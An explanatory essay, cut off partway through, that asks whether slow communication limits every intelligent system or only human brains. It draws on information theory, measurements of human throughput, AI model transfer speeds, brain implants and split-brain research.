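# Is communication bandwidth a limit on every intelligent system, or only on human brains?

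## What would it mean for communication to limit every intelligent system?

People, animals and AI models often need something that another of their kind has already learned. People pass it on through speech, writing, demonstration and practice, all of which are slow. Whether it has to be slow is an open question in philosophy of mind, information theory, neuroscience and, more recently, AI research. Any set of separate intelligent agents may face the same difficulty, or the slowness may come from human brains in particular, which have no way to copy their contents out.

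Surgery is an example of how slowly people pass on skills. To become a certified general surgeon in the United States, a medical school graduate needs at least five years of residency and at least 850 operations, including at least 200 in the chief resident year, according to the American Board of Surgery's *Certification Process*. Training takes this long even though the resident's teachers already have the skill when it begins.

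An AI model can be copied between machines in minutes or seconds over a fast link. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published its model Kimi K3 as a download of 1.56 terabytes, or about 12.5 trillion bits, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). A data-centre link of 100 billion bits per second moves it in roughly two minutes, and a home connection a hundredth as fast takes three and a half hours. Transfers between machines in one cluster are faster still. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes how engineers cut the transfer of an earlier Moonshot model, with a trillion adjustable numbers, from 53 seconds to 7.2. *fabric-lib* (2025) transfers models of that size in 1.3 seconds, with 256 chips sending to 128 others at once. Moonshot AI's own transfer tool, *Checkpoint Engine*, updates thousands of chips in about 20 seconds. At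 these speeds, other steps can take longer than the transfer itself, as in an early version of the LMSYS design, where registering the memory with the network hardware took tens of seconds.

Comparing a surgeon's training with copying an AI model is somewhat unfair to the surgeon. A resident has to learn new skills without losing what they already know, while the receiving computer loads a file and learns nothing. Moonshot also had to train the model first, so copying only avoids training it again. A fairer comparison would be one AI model learning a skill from another, separately trained model without losing what it already has. That is much harder than copying a file, and much of the disagreement is about how much harder.

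### Bits, and why they are not knowledge

The *bit* comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon's information theory. In *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949), Warren Weaver explains it in terms of choice. A sender who picks between two equally likely messages conveys one bit, and one who picks among 16 conveys four, because 2⁴ = 16. In general, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of equally likely messages.

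*Bandwidth*, in the sense of channel capacity, is the number of bits per second that a link can carry reliably. *Throughput* is the number that the sender or receiver actually uses for a task, and it can be far lower. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives figures of 4,750 to 23,850 bits per second for compressed telephone sound, and about 39 bits per second for the information in speech, averaged over 17 languages. Even at the lowest telephone rate, the words account for less than one per cent of the bits carried, and a line with more bandwidth would not make the caller talk faster.

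Neither number measures knowledge. Weaver gives the example of a sender with only two possible messages, the word "Yes" and the whole text of the King James Bible. Sending the Bible then takes one bit, but the receiver must already have a copy. Xie and Alanwar describe ordinary language similarly. They treat a word as an index into a codebook that speaker and listener share, so the listener already has the content. A 20-year-old native speaker of American English knows about 42,000 dictionary words. Picking one at random conveys about 15 bits, and less in real speech, where some words are much more likely than others. Such a short message can communicate a lot because the listener spent two decades building the codebook. A terabyte of text, despite containing far more bits, conveys no knowledge to people who can't read the language it's written in.

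### Capacity, translation and uptake

Sharing information can go wrong because the channel has too little capacity. For example, a video call may freeze on a hotel's wireless connection, and a faster connection fixes the problem.

It can also go wrong in *translation*. Every mind or model has an *internal code* (or *representation*), the patterns of activity or connection strengths that stand for things, and translation turns a message in one system's code into a form another system's code can use. In a parlour game where one player describes a picture and another draws it without seeing it, the drawing never quite matches. Partners get quicker at such tasks with practice. In experiments that Xie and Alanwar cite, pairs referred repeatedly to the same abstract figures, and a long description of someone skating with both arms stuck out in front shrank over the rounds to "the ice skater". A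 newcomer who hears those three words perfectly still may not know which figure to pick. A longer description or a few rounds of play would help the newcomer, but more bandwidth would not.

*Uptake* is the lasting change in a receiver that lets it use what it was sent. A person can understand every sentence in a swimming manual and still be unable to swim. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* borrows Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. It is hard to communicate because the teacher cannot put it into sentences and the learner has to build it up through practice.

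Weaver sorted communication problems in a similar way in 1949: how accurately the symbols arrive, how precisely they convey the intended meaning, and how effectively that meaning changes what the receiver does. The third is a bit wider than uptake, because an order that a soldier obeys and then forgets still counts as effective communication. Weaver also pointed out that any limit on the accuracy of the symbols limits meaning and effect too, since both depend on the symbols that arrive. However, even a perfect channel does not guarantee that the receiver will understand or learn anything.

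Capacity probably accounts for little of the surgeon's five years, since a resident can download every surgical textbook in an afternoon. Translation accounts for some of the time, because a senior surgeon cannot fully say what the right tension on a suture feels like, and uptake seems to account for a lot. Some of the time has other causes. Hospitals have only so many patients, and examiners want a long record before they trust anyone.

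### What an AI model has to pass on

A language model is a program that predicts text. It reads and writes *tokens*, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of how models communicate, Liu (2026) says one token carries at most 15 to 17 bits of information. By Weaver's logarithm, those limits correspond to vocabularies of roughly 33,000 to 131,000 tokens.

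Given the text "The surgeon closed the", the model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the lists using information from earlier tokens, so by the upper layers the list for "closed" can reflect that a surgeon did the closing. The list for one token at one layer is called a *hidden state*, and in the models Liu has in mind it typically holds 4,096 numbers or more. The model uses the final hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, perhaps "wound", adds it to the text and repeats the process.

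To avoid reprocessing the whole text each time, the model stores two more lists of numbers for every earlier token at every layer. The key is used to find which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one, and the value holds what that earlier token contributes. Together, the keys and values make up the *KV cache*, which is like a reader's notes on the text so far, except that only a suitable model can use them.

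All of this computation depends on the *weights*, the adjustable numbers that hold what the network has learned and determine how each layer turns one list into the next. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so its file uses about four and a half bits for each one. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use and change during training. A training program compares the model's prediction with the right answer and, as Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* explains, works out whether to raise or lower each weight. A multiplier called the learning rate sets how far each weight moves.

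A model with a single weight can illustrate the step. It multiplies its input by the weight, which starts at 2. Given an input of 3, it outputs 6, but the right answer is 9. The squared error is 9, and calculus shows that it falls at a rate of 18 per unit as the weight rises. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight moves from 2 to 2.18, and the next output is 6.54, which is slightly closer to 9. For a real model, the same calculation gives one such rate for every weight, and the full list of rates is the *gradient*. Without compression, the gradient from even one short example therefore has as many entries as the model has weights.

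Engineers can therefore send more than text from one model to another. *Latent communication* passes hidden states, KV caches or similar internal numbers. *Weight averaging*, or *merging*, combines models by averaging their weights or the changes to their weights. *Distillation* trains one model to imitate another's outputs, and is the closest of these to an apprenticeship. A KV cache from another model can affect what a model writes next, but it doesn't change the weights, so it is not uptake as defined above. Saving the cache and reloading it later blurs this distinction somewhat. Merging and distillation do make lasting changes to the weights, but experimenters have to test whether those changes carry the intended knowledge.

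### A limit that exists and a limit that matters

Hardly anyone disputes that some limit on communication exists. Every program needs hardware to communicate, as *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) stresses, and hardware obeys physics. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists bounds that would hold even for a machine far more capable than people, including the speed of light and the maximum information that a finite space with finite energy can contain. It adds that such bounds do not make it easy to predict whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

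Here, a limit is tight if loosening it alone would change what the agent can do. The capacity of a telephone line is a real limit, but not a tight one for conversation. Tightness also depends on the task. A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves to choose from, so announcing a move takes about five bits, and grandmasters have played by postcard. Teaching someone to play like a grandmaster would require sending far more information, so postcards could be a tight limit on that task.

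Whether communication limits a system also depends on the agent. *Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017) proposes that the fundamental difference between human and machine intelligence is the "embodiment factor", the ratio between an entity's ability to communicate information and its ability to compute it. An agent that can compute far more than it can send is more likely to be limited by its channel. By this measure, a faster processor makes the imbalance worse if the link stays the same.

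### The possible answers and what would count for them

On one view, communication limits every intelligent system, tightly enough that it would shape any group of agents. A mathematical result that doesn't depend on neurons would give this view some initial support. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, review one such result, in which the time a group needs to compute a shared answer scales inversely with the network's *conductance*. Conductance is, loosely, the total capacity of the links between two parts of a network, relative to the size of the smaller part, for the split that makes this ratio lowest. If twenty highly capable agents are divided between two rooms connected by one telephone, the telephone limits how fast they can share information between the rooms. The formula is general, but the link capacities depend on the hardware. Hemmatian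 and colleagues describe links between AI agents as potentially fast and nearly lossless, and place the typical bottleneck of a mixed group at the link between people and machines.

So the general view needs experiments too, ones in which better links improve a group's work and more capable agents do not. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) reports a similar result. In the society it examines, the main limit was how the agents were connected, not how capable they were. But it measures how many agents adopted a shared convention, not how well they solved problems, and its data come mainly from a single platform. It also concerns the pattern of connections, not their capacity in bits per second. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which a group that communicates must beat independent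 agents with the same total token budget, since every message uses tokens that an agent could have spent on its own attempt. If communicating groups kept losing under that rule however fast their links were, communication would start to look like a general burden, but one that comes from writing and reading messages rather than from the capacity of the channel.

Others, including the psychologist Griffiths (2020) in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, hold that the limit is an artefact of human brains. An intelligent system that could pass on what it has learned far more easily than humans can would support this view. Copies of one model are the obvious candidates, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has emphasised what they can share. But they are an easy case, because they start with the same internal code, which two people never do. If separately trained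 models turned out to need something as long as a residency, the cause would have to be separate learning rather than brain tissue. Quick exchange between models with different designs and histories would be stronger evidence for the view, provided that each kept its other abilities. So would evidence from people freed from the constraint, perhaps by something like the artificial link between brains that the philosopher Paul Churchland imagined.

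There may also be a minimum amount of resources that any intelligent system needs to communicate, with people using far more than that minimum. Supporting this claim would require calculating the minimum, measuring what people and machines each use to pass on the same piece of knowledge, and finding a wide gap between the minimum and what people use. File-transfer speeds alone would not be enough, because they measure how fast bits move, not what it takes to translate the knowledge and absorb it. Even a minimum far below what people use could limit machines if they came to operate close to it.

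The answer may differ for capacity, translation and uptake. For example, physics might set only a distant limit on capacity, while translation might be a problem for any two systems that learned separately and slow uptake might be mostly a human problem. An experiment that widens a channel directly tests only whether capacity is a limit, so a null result would leave open whether translation or uptake is.

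## How fast do people pass on knowledge, and what sets the pace?

People seem to take in and act on information at between 5 and 50 bits per second, whatever they are doing. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister gathered measurements from laboratory experiments, office work and competitive games, some dating from the 1950s, and put the typical throughput, as distinct from bandwidth, at about 10 bits per second.

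### Counting the bits in behaviour

Zheng and Meister start from a task and ask how many different things the person could do in the next second that would change the result. For a typist copying a manuscript, what matters is which keys they press. A very fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second. (The average among 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study was 51 a minute, according to The New York Times (2024).) With five characters to a word and about one bit to a character, the sum is:

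2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

English carries only one bit per character, compared with five for a keyboard with 32 equally likely keys, because it is so predictable that a reader who has got as far as "tomorr" hardly needs the rest. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random characters. Ten bits can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities, which is why Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

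The method deliberately ignores many details of behavior. Keystrokes of 91 and 92 milliseconds count as the same action because they produce the same letter, and yawns hardly count at all. The information is H(A) − H(A|C), where H(A) is the uncertainty about what the person will do in the next second. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the task and everything that has happened so far. For a typist who makes no mistakes, H(A|C) is zero, because an observer with the manuscript knows which key comes next.

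Zheng and Meister's other estimates follow the same logic:

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits after five minutes' study | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | Two to ten lights, in random order | about 5 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | About 2⁶⁵ arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
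| Listening to English | 160 words a minute | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | About 2²²⁶ possible orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | Seven to nine letters per glance | 28–45 |
| Recognising drawings of objects | Usually two objects in half a second | 30–50 |

Zheng and Meister describe many of their figures as rough, probably accurate to within a factor of two. Their figure for expert Tetris players, about 7 bits per second, doesn't seem to follow from the inputs they give. Choosing among 36 possible placements for a piece conveys up to 5.2 bits, so placing three or four pieces a second would give 16 to 21 bits per second. The discrepancy hardly affects their main comparison, which is with the senses.

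A cone cell, which handles daylight vision, can transmit about 270 bits per second. Each eye has some 6 million cones, which together can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, roughly 100 million times the typist's rate. This ratio probably overstates the gap, because it compares the cones' capacity with the typist's actual throughput. Neighbouring cones usually receive much the same light, and few scenes use the full capacity of every cone. But the optic nerve, which carries the signal after the retina has compressed it, can still carry up to 100 million bits per second, or 10 million times the typist's rate.

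### Why fast languages carry less per syllable

The figure of 39 bits per second for speech comes from Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019). *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* compared 17 languages, using recordings of native speakers reading translations of the same texts aloud. The researchers counted the syllables per second and estimated how much information a syllable carries in each language, which depends on how hard the syllable is to guess. Multiplying the syllable rate by the information per syllable gives bits per second.

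The languages studied carried 5 to 8 bits of information per syllable, but nearly all conveyed close to 39 bits per second, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from CNRS, the French national research centre. To reach that rate, a speaker needs 7.8 syllables a second at 5 bits per syllable, but only 4.9 at 8 bits. Japanese and Spanish speakers produce about 50 per cent more syllables per second than Vietnamese and Thai speakers, as co-author Dan Dediu explains in Language Magazine.

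Syllables in faster languages tend to carry less information because those languages have fewer kinds of syllable. Dediu says English has about 11 times as many as Japanese. If all the syllables in each language were equally likely, an English syllable would carry about 3.5 bits more than a Japanese one. The real difference is smaller because some syllables are much more common than others.

This doesn't explain why the products agree. A language with 8-bit syllables, spoken at 7.8 syllables a second, would convey 62 bits per second, and none of the 17 languages comes close. Some limit on speakers or listeners seems to hold the rate down, and it may not be specific to the voice. *Professional or Amateur*, a paper on working memory, suggests that signed languages convey meaning at a similar rate, citing interpreters' ability to translate between speech and signing in real time.

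In the table, the rates of 39 bits per second for speech and 13 for listening are closer than they look. Zheng and Meister get 13 by counting one bit per character at 160 words a minute. They point out that the 39 still includes much of the redundancy in language, so the true rate for speech is lower.

### Mouth, fingers or brain?

The parlour game Twenty Questions suggests that people are not much faster at tasks that need no movement, so the mouth and fingers are probably not the slow part. One player takes a few seconds to think of something, and the other tries to guess it. A guesser who usually wins with 20 yes-or-no questions can tell apart about a million things (2²⁰), so the first player's choice carries about 20 bits of information. That again comes to 10 bits per second or less.

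In blindfolded cube solving, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, then put on a blindfold and solve it from memory, so looking and moving can be timed separately. In 2023 the American speedcuber Tommy Cherry took 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds of inspection. He therefore took in the 65 bits needed to specify the cube's arrangement at 11.8 bits per second. He spent the other seven seconds or so turning the cube, at about 9 bits per second. Zheng and Meister argue that if the hands were a serious limit, the inspection should have been much quicker than the turning.

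Card memorisers take in the order of a pack slightly faster than the competitor takes in the cube, even though they have to retain it for five minutes. Zheng and Meister use this to answer the objection that inspection is slow only because the competitor has to memorise the cube. So having to remember something for longer doesn't seem to slow the intake. Getting anything into memory could still be what takes the time, but that would slow a student just as much.

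Slow or noisy nerve cells probably don't set the pace. A single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person does, and a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce the simple decisions that monkeys make in experiments. A brain could hold a huge number of these circuits. Yet people at a party follow only one conversation at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider one line of play at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller "if we could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel".

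Zheng and Meister's best guess is that the cause is evolutionary. Early nervous systems steered animals towards food, and an animal can be in only one place and make only one move at a time. Human thought may have inherited this one-at-a-time limit. They admit that this explanation doesn't identify the circuit responsible and that they know of no convincing proposal for one.

### How fast brain implants have become

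Elon Musk has said that Neuralink, his company, aims to build a high-bandwidth link between brains and computers because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that such a link would still run at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would work just as well.

The closest thing to a test comes from implants that record brain activity while a paralysed person tries to speak. A program then turns the signals into text. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* lists a record of 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and 62 with a vocabulary of 125,000. At Zheng and Meister's rate of five bits a word, those speeds are about 6.5 and 5.2 bits per second, without allowing for errors. In the trial with the larger vocabulary, the program got about 24 per cent of the words wrong, according to *Brain-to-Language Decoding*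 (2026).

Since then, accuracy and reliability have improved more than speed. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, communicating almost 2 million words at an average of 56 a minute, or 4.7 bits per second, and kept a full-time job. When researchers gave him sentences to say, the system got more than 99 per cent of the words right.

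Words per minute can be a misleading measure of how much information someone conveys. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) lists a system that turned attempted speech into a synthetic voice at 90.9 words a minute when the user chose from 50 set phrases, and at 47.5 with a vocabulary of 1,024 words. The faster setting probably conveyed less information per second. Choosing one of 50 phrases conveys at most 5.6 bits, so if a phrase averages five words, 90.9 words a minute is at most 1.7 bits per second, compared with about 4 for the slower setting. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) similarly notes that, even at the same error rate, picking the right word out of ten resolves much less uncertainty than picking it out of a thousand.

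None of these devices has reached 10 bits per second, so they haven't really tested the prediction. They also decode attempts to speak, which are probably no faster than speech. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, accepts that a faster stream of plans or meanings might exist deeper in the brain, and treats its size as an open empirical question. But a device that read this stream would also pick up words the person was only considering or had decided not to say. The user would have to confirm which ones they meant, and Jiang expects this step to become the limit as implants improve.

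A brain implant may need to record detailed signals even when the message it decodes is slow. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of the implant maker Paradromics compares the problem to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate even though the plate number takes only a few bytes to send.

### What the count leaves out

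Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that Zheng and Meister leave out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. He told The New York Times that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Sauerbrei and J. Andrew Pruszynski later published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second" (2025). *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) cites the reply as an example of resistance to Zheng and Meister's claim.

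Angle estimates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second (14 × log₂10 × 10), based on 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, recorded ten times a second. This figure assumes that each posture is described from scratch, and is not a measurement of what the brain does. A standing person's knees barely move in a tenth of a second, so the real figure could be much lower, although recording joint angles more finely would raise it.

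Zheng and Meister would presumably answer that a typist's posture doesn't change the text. That is fair for typing, but on an icy pavement staying upright is the task, so every ankle correction counts toward the rate. One of their calculations suggests that automatic control can also be slow. They calculated a rate of 0.62 bits per second from data on tethered flies that tried to turn as the scene around them rotated. That is about a hundredth of what a single neuron in the fly's visual system conveys about the same kind of motion. But the data cover only one dimension of flight, and a fly may do better when flying freely.

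Sauerbrei therefore disagrees with Zheng and Meister mostly about what to count, and hardly at all about conscious tasks. But the choice of what to count matters for passing on knowledge, because much of what a surgeon learns during a residency is fine control of the hands, and a count of deliberate choices leaves most of that out.

### What a sentence leaves out

Learners can take in the words of a subject fairly quickly, even at human speeds. A surgical textbook of a million words holds about 5 million bits at one bit per character, and a resident could read it in 31 to 50 hours at the rates in the table. Memorising it would take longer and would not be enough to make the resident a surgeon.

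Much of what the textbook lacks is tacit knowledge. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term and summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples is riding a bicycle. Cyclists keep their balance by steering towards the side they are falling towards, and for a given lean, the curvature of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner upright, so knowledge can be tacit even when somebody has put it into words.

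Skills also depend on the body of the person who has them. Jiang considers copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. For the copy to work immediately, it would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscle control, senses and experience. More precise brain stimulation might speed up practice without replacing it. Jiang leaves open whether facts and concepts, which depend less on the body, could be written into a brain directly.

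Practice can speed up communication even when the body can't move. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes a paralysed man who typed through an implant by attempting finger movements. His speed rose over the sessions from 30–40 characters a minute to 110, although the researchers kept the decoder's design fixed and its accuracy stayed about the same. The final speed is still only about 1.8 bits per second.

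Experiences are also hard to pass on, for partly different reasons. In *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States* (2023), the AI researchers Xu Ji, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues treat the richness of an experience as the amount of information in it, and its ineffability as the amount lost as the experience becomes thought and then words. In their model, working memory settles into one of a limited number of stable patterns. Many slightly different experiences lead to the same pattern, so the differences between them are lost.

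Suppose, for illustration, that a person can see 1,024 equally likely shades of red, so each sighting carries 10 bits. Working memory can keep only 64 shades distinct, or 6 bits, and the person's language has eight words for them, or 3 bits. The person loses four bits between seeing the shade and holding it in memory, and three more in naming it. Talking for longer can supply those last three bits, perhaps by adding "like old brick, but darker", but it can't restore the first four because the speaker no longer has them.

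How much a speaker conveys also depends on the listener. Ji and colleagues argue that people whose minds work similarly can communicate their experiences to each other better. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) also attributes ineffability to lost information. It says the optic nerve carries tens of millions of bits per second, while people can consciously report at most a few hundred. That limit is still well above Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second, which shows how much these figures depend on what one counts.

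### How far the human figures reach

Other minds can exceed the human rate. Zheng and Meister name machines as an exception, and mention that StarCraft tournaments admit programs only if they are slowed to a rate of actions that people can sustain. This is evidence that programs can act faster than people, but not necessarily that they can pass on knowledge faster.

Zheng and Meister suggest that people think slowly because their ancestors had only one body to steer. If they are right, a mind with no body, or with several, need not have the same limit, though this is still a guess. Comparing species might help test the idea, but Zheng and Meister could find no attempt to measure the throughput of even a whole fly.

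The limits of human minds may have shaped language. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, simulated codes that keep *predictive information* low, meaning the information that the earlier part of a message shares with the later part. These codes broke messages into separate, meaningful parts that resemble words and phrases, and real languages also had less predictive information than comparison versions. A mind with much more memory might not need a code like this, but any system that sends its messages one piece at a time and has to keep track of what came before could face some of the same pressure.

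The loss that Ji and colleagues describe affects any system that sends less than it holds. A language model, for example, loses information when it turns a hidden state into a token. Engineers can send the hidden state instead, but nobody can yet send a thought directly.

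## What happens when brains are joined by a wider channel?

The two halves of a person's brain exchange information without words, mostly through the *corpus callosum*, a thick bundle of nerve fibres. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland (1981) asked whether two people could do the same through an artificial link. He argues that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a false theory of the mind, which neuroscience will eventually replace, and the link belongs to one of three futures he imagines to show what the replacement might be. He admits that all three are speculative, but several steps of the argument rest on claims that researchers can check.

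### Churchland's artificial link

Churchland begins with a single brain, treating its hemispheres as two physically distinct systems that can each work alone. When surgeons cut the corpus callosum, usually to treat severe epilepsy, each hemisphere loses information it used to get from the other. People born without a corpus callosum (*callosal agenesis*) show little or no such loss, apparently because their hemispheres have learned to use less direct routes. Churchland takes this as a sign that the hemispheres of an ordinary brain also have to learn to use what they receive from each other.

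He then estimates how much they exchange. He puts the number of fibres at about 200 million and assumes that each can be in one of two states every second, which is one bit:

200,000,000 fibres × 1 bit/s = 200,000,000 bits/s

He estimates that spoken English has a capacity of less than 500 bits per second, so the link between the hemispheres could carry at least 400,000 times as much.

Churchland asks why two brains couldn't learn to communicate on that scale if two hemispheres can. A device in each person's brain would convert neural activity into microwaves, transmit them from an aerial in the forehead, and convert incoming microwaves back into neural activity. Nerve cells would grow their own connections to the device, and its users would gradually learn to exchange information through it. Churchland imagines what this might do for hockey teams, ballet companies and research teams. Speech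 might die out, and libraries would fill with recordings of neural activity.

### How much crosses between the hemispheres

Churchland calls one bit per fibre a conservative estimate, and for a single fibre it probably is. At the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister give for a neuron in the cortex, the total would be 2 billion bits per second. But multiplying by the number of fibres assumes that each one carries information that the others don't. If the fibres came in groups of 100, and all the fibres in a group always carried the same signal, his total would fall from 200 million to 2 million. His figure is a rough estimate of bandwidth, and the hemispheres' actual throughput could be much lower.

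Even if Churchland's total for the link between the hemispheres were a thousand times too high, the link could still carry 400 times as much as his figure for speech, which is well above the 39 bits per second that Coupé and colleagues found. It is less clear how much of this traffic resembles anything one person would want to tell another. In the visual part of the corpus callosum, for example, the fibres form an orderly map of the visual field, so many of them presumably help join the two halves of a scene.

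Signals also take a rather long time to cross the link. *Time is of the essence* (1994) puts the one-way delay along an average insulated fibre between the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, at more than 25 milliseconds. A signal and its reply would therefore take at least 50 milliseconds, allowing at most 20 exchanges a second. The paper conjectures that the hemispheres specialise because of this delay, since a task that needs fast back-and-forth works better within one hemisphere. A radio link between two people would add almost no delay, but signals would still take time to cross each brain.

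### Patients with a cut corpus callosum

In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech and the right hand, while the right hemisphere controls the left hand. Researchers can therefore find out what each hemisphere has access to by asking for different kinds of response. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, quotes an example from the neuroscientist Michael Miller. A *split-brain patient*, whose corpus callosum surgeons have cut, holds a comb in the left hand with eyes closed. The patient can't name it but, when asked to use it, runs it through their hair.

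Some patients seem to get information between hemispheres by other means. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which researchers flashed a digit to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to indicate a higher or lower number, until he said the right one. Picking out one of ten digits takes about 3.3 bits, and each gesture supplied roughly one. This could be two minds communicating through a very narrow channel or, as de Haan and colleagues point out, one mind that knew the digit all along and needed help to say it.

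Other information crosses without such tricks. Wherever a flash appears in view, split-brain patients can usually report it and its location, with either hand or in words. They can also judge whether two line segments on opposite sides would meet if extended, although most can't say whether two pictures on opposite sides match. De Haan and colleagues list three possible explanations: the surgeons left deeper connections in the brain intact, each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, and patients use subtle cues such as small eye movements. These may work together, and their importance probably varies between patients.

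How much of the corpus callosum people need is a separate question. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared BT, a man whose surgeons had left about a centimetre of it at the back, with three patients whose surgeons had cut all of it. In one test, an experimenter touched a spot on a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient indicated the same spot on that hand or the matching spot on the other.

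| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

Guessing would be right 20 or 25 per cent of the time, depending on the version of the test. BT's result surprised the researchers, who had expected him to fail at touch because the part he had kept, the *splenium*, usually handles vision. He also passed their tests of naming objects, following spoken instructions and copying patterns with blocks. The brain scans were consistent with his behaviour. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients with some fibres left, and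 that this coordination broke down only in patients with none.

These tests can't show that the brain needs very little bandwidth to work as a whole. Identifying one finger out of five takes only 2.3 bits, so BT's perfect score requires a few bits to cross on each trial. If he kept one per cent of his fibres, they could still carry 2 million bits per second by Churchland's method, and a bedside test couldn't distinguish this from a link of 10 bits per second. The failures are more informative, because the other three patients couldn't reliably get even 2.3 bits from one hand to the other, although their deeper connections were intact. Simulations in an abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2025) also suggest that those deeper connections alone can't support widespread coordination between the hemispheres.

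BT's brain may have needed time to adapt. The researchers first tested him nearly six years after surgery, but some earlier patients left with only a splenium showed specific deficits when tested within six months of theirs. Miller told Fernandez that he suspects the brain reorganises in the first year. The team still doesn't know whether there is a critical number of fibres, or whether BT had any deficits early on.

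### Growing up together

Two adults who received Churchland's device would differ from two hemispheres, which develop together, share a body and learn from the same events. Callosal agenesis is also weaker support for his argument than it first appears. Brain scans of people born with a missing or malformed corpus callosum have revealed unusual nerve tracts that cross through the midbrain and the underside of the forebrain. These people's brains grew new connections early in life, when this is easiest, rather than just learning to use the ordinary detours.

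BT is a better precedent for adults because he had his operation at 22. But his hemispheres had been fully connected until then, so he may only have had to reroute signals that each hemisphere could already use. Two strangers would have to learn from scratch what each other's signals meant.

Joined brains might learn to use each other's signals. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) argues that the cortex can learn to use almost any signal with a regular pattern. When surgeons redirected signals from the eyes of young animals to the area of the cortex that normally handles sound, that area developed visual representations. Adults can learn to see, to a limited degree, through a display that presses patterns onto the tongue. In another experiment, rats with electrodes in two parts of the brain learned to adjust the activity of their motor cortex using feedback delivered to their visual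 cortex.

The adult brain is less flexible than this may suggest. Damage to the area responsible for colour vision can leave an adult permanently colour-blind, while a young child with the same damage would probably recover. Camera signals delivered to the tongue are also easier to learn than signals from another person, because they change predictably when the user moves, whereas another person's brain activity depends on what that person is doing and remembering. Learning would also depend on how closely the two people's internal codes matched to begin with.

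Sotala and Valpola would put an *exocortex*, an artificial extension of the cortex, between the two brains. They expect a brain to need at least days, and more likely months or years, to integrate one. If everyone learned a standard interface, though, each person would go through that slow step only once, and two strangers could then connect immediately, much as strangers who share a language can start talking. A standard interface would not necessarily let them absorb each other's skills any faster.

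### Links between two brains

The closest natural case is Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects one twin's thalamus, which relays sensory signals, to the other's, and seems to let sensations pass between them. Their family says that Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana doesn't, and that Tatiana has tried to scrape it off her own tongue while only Krista was eating it.

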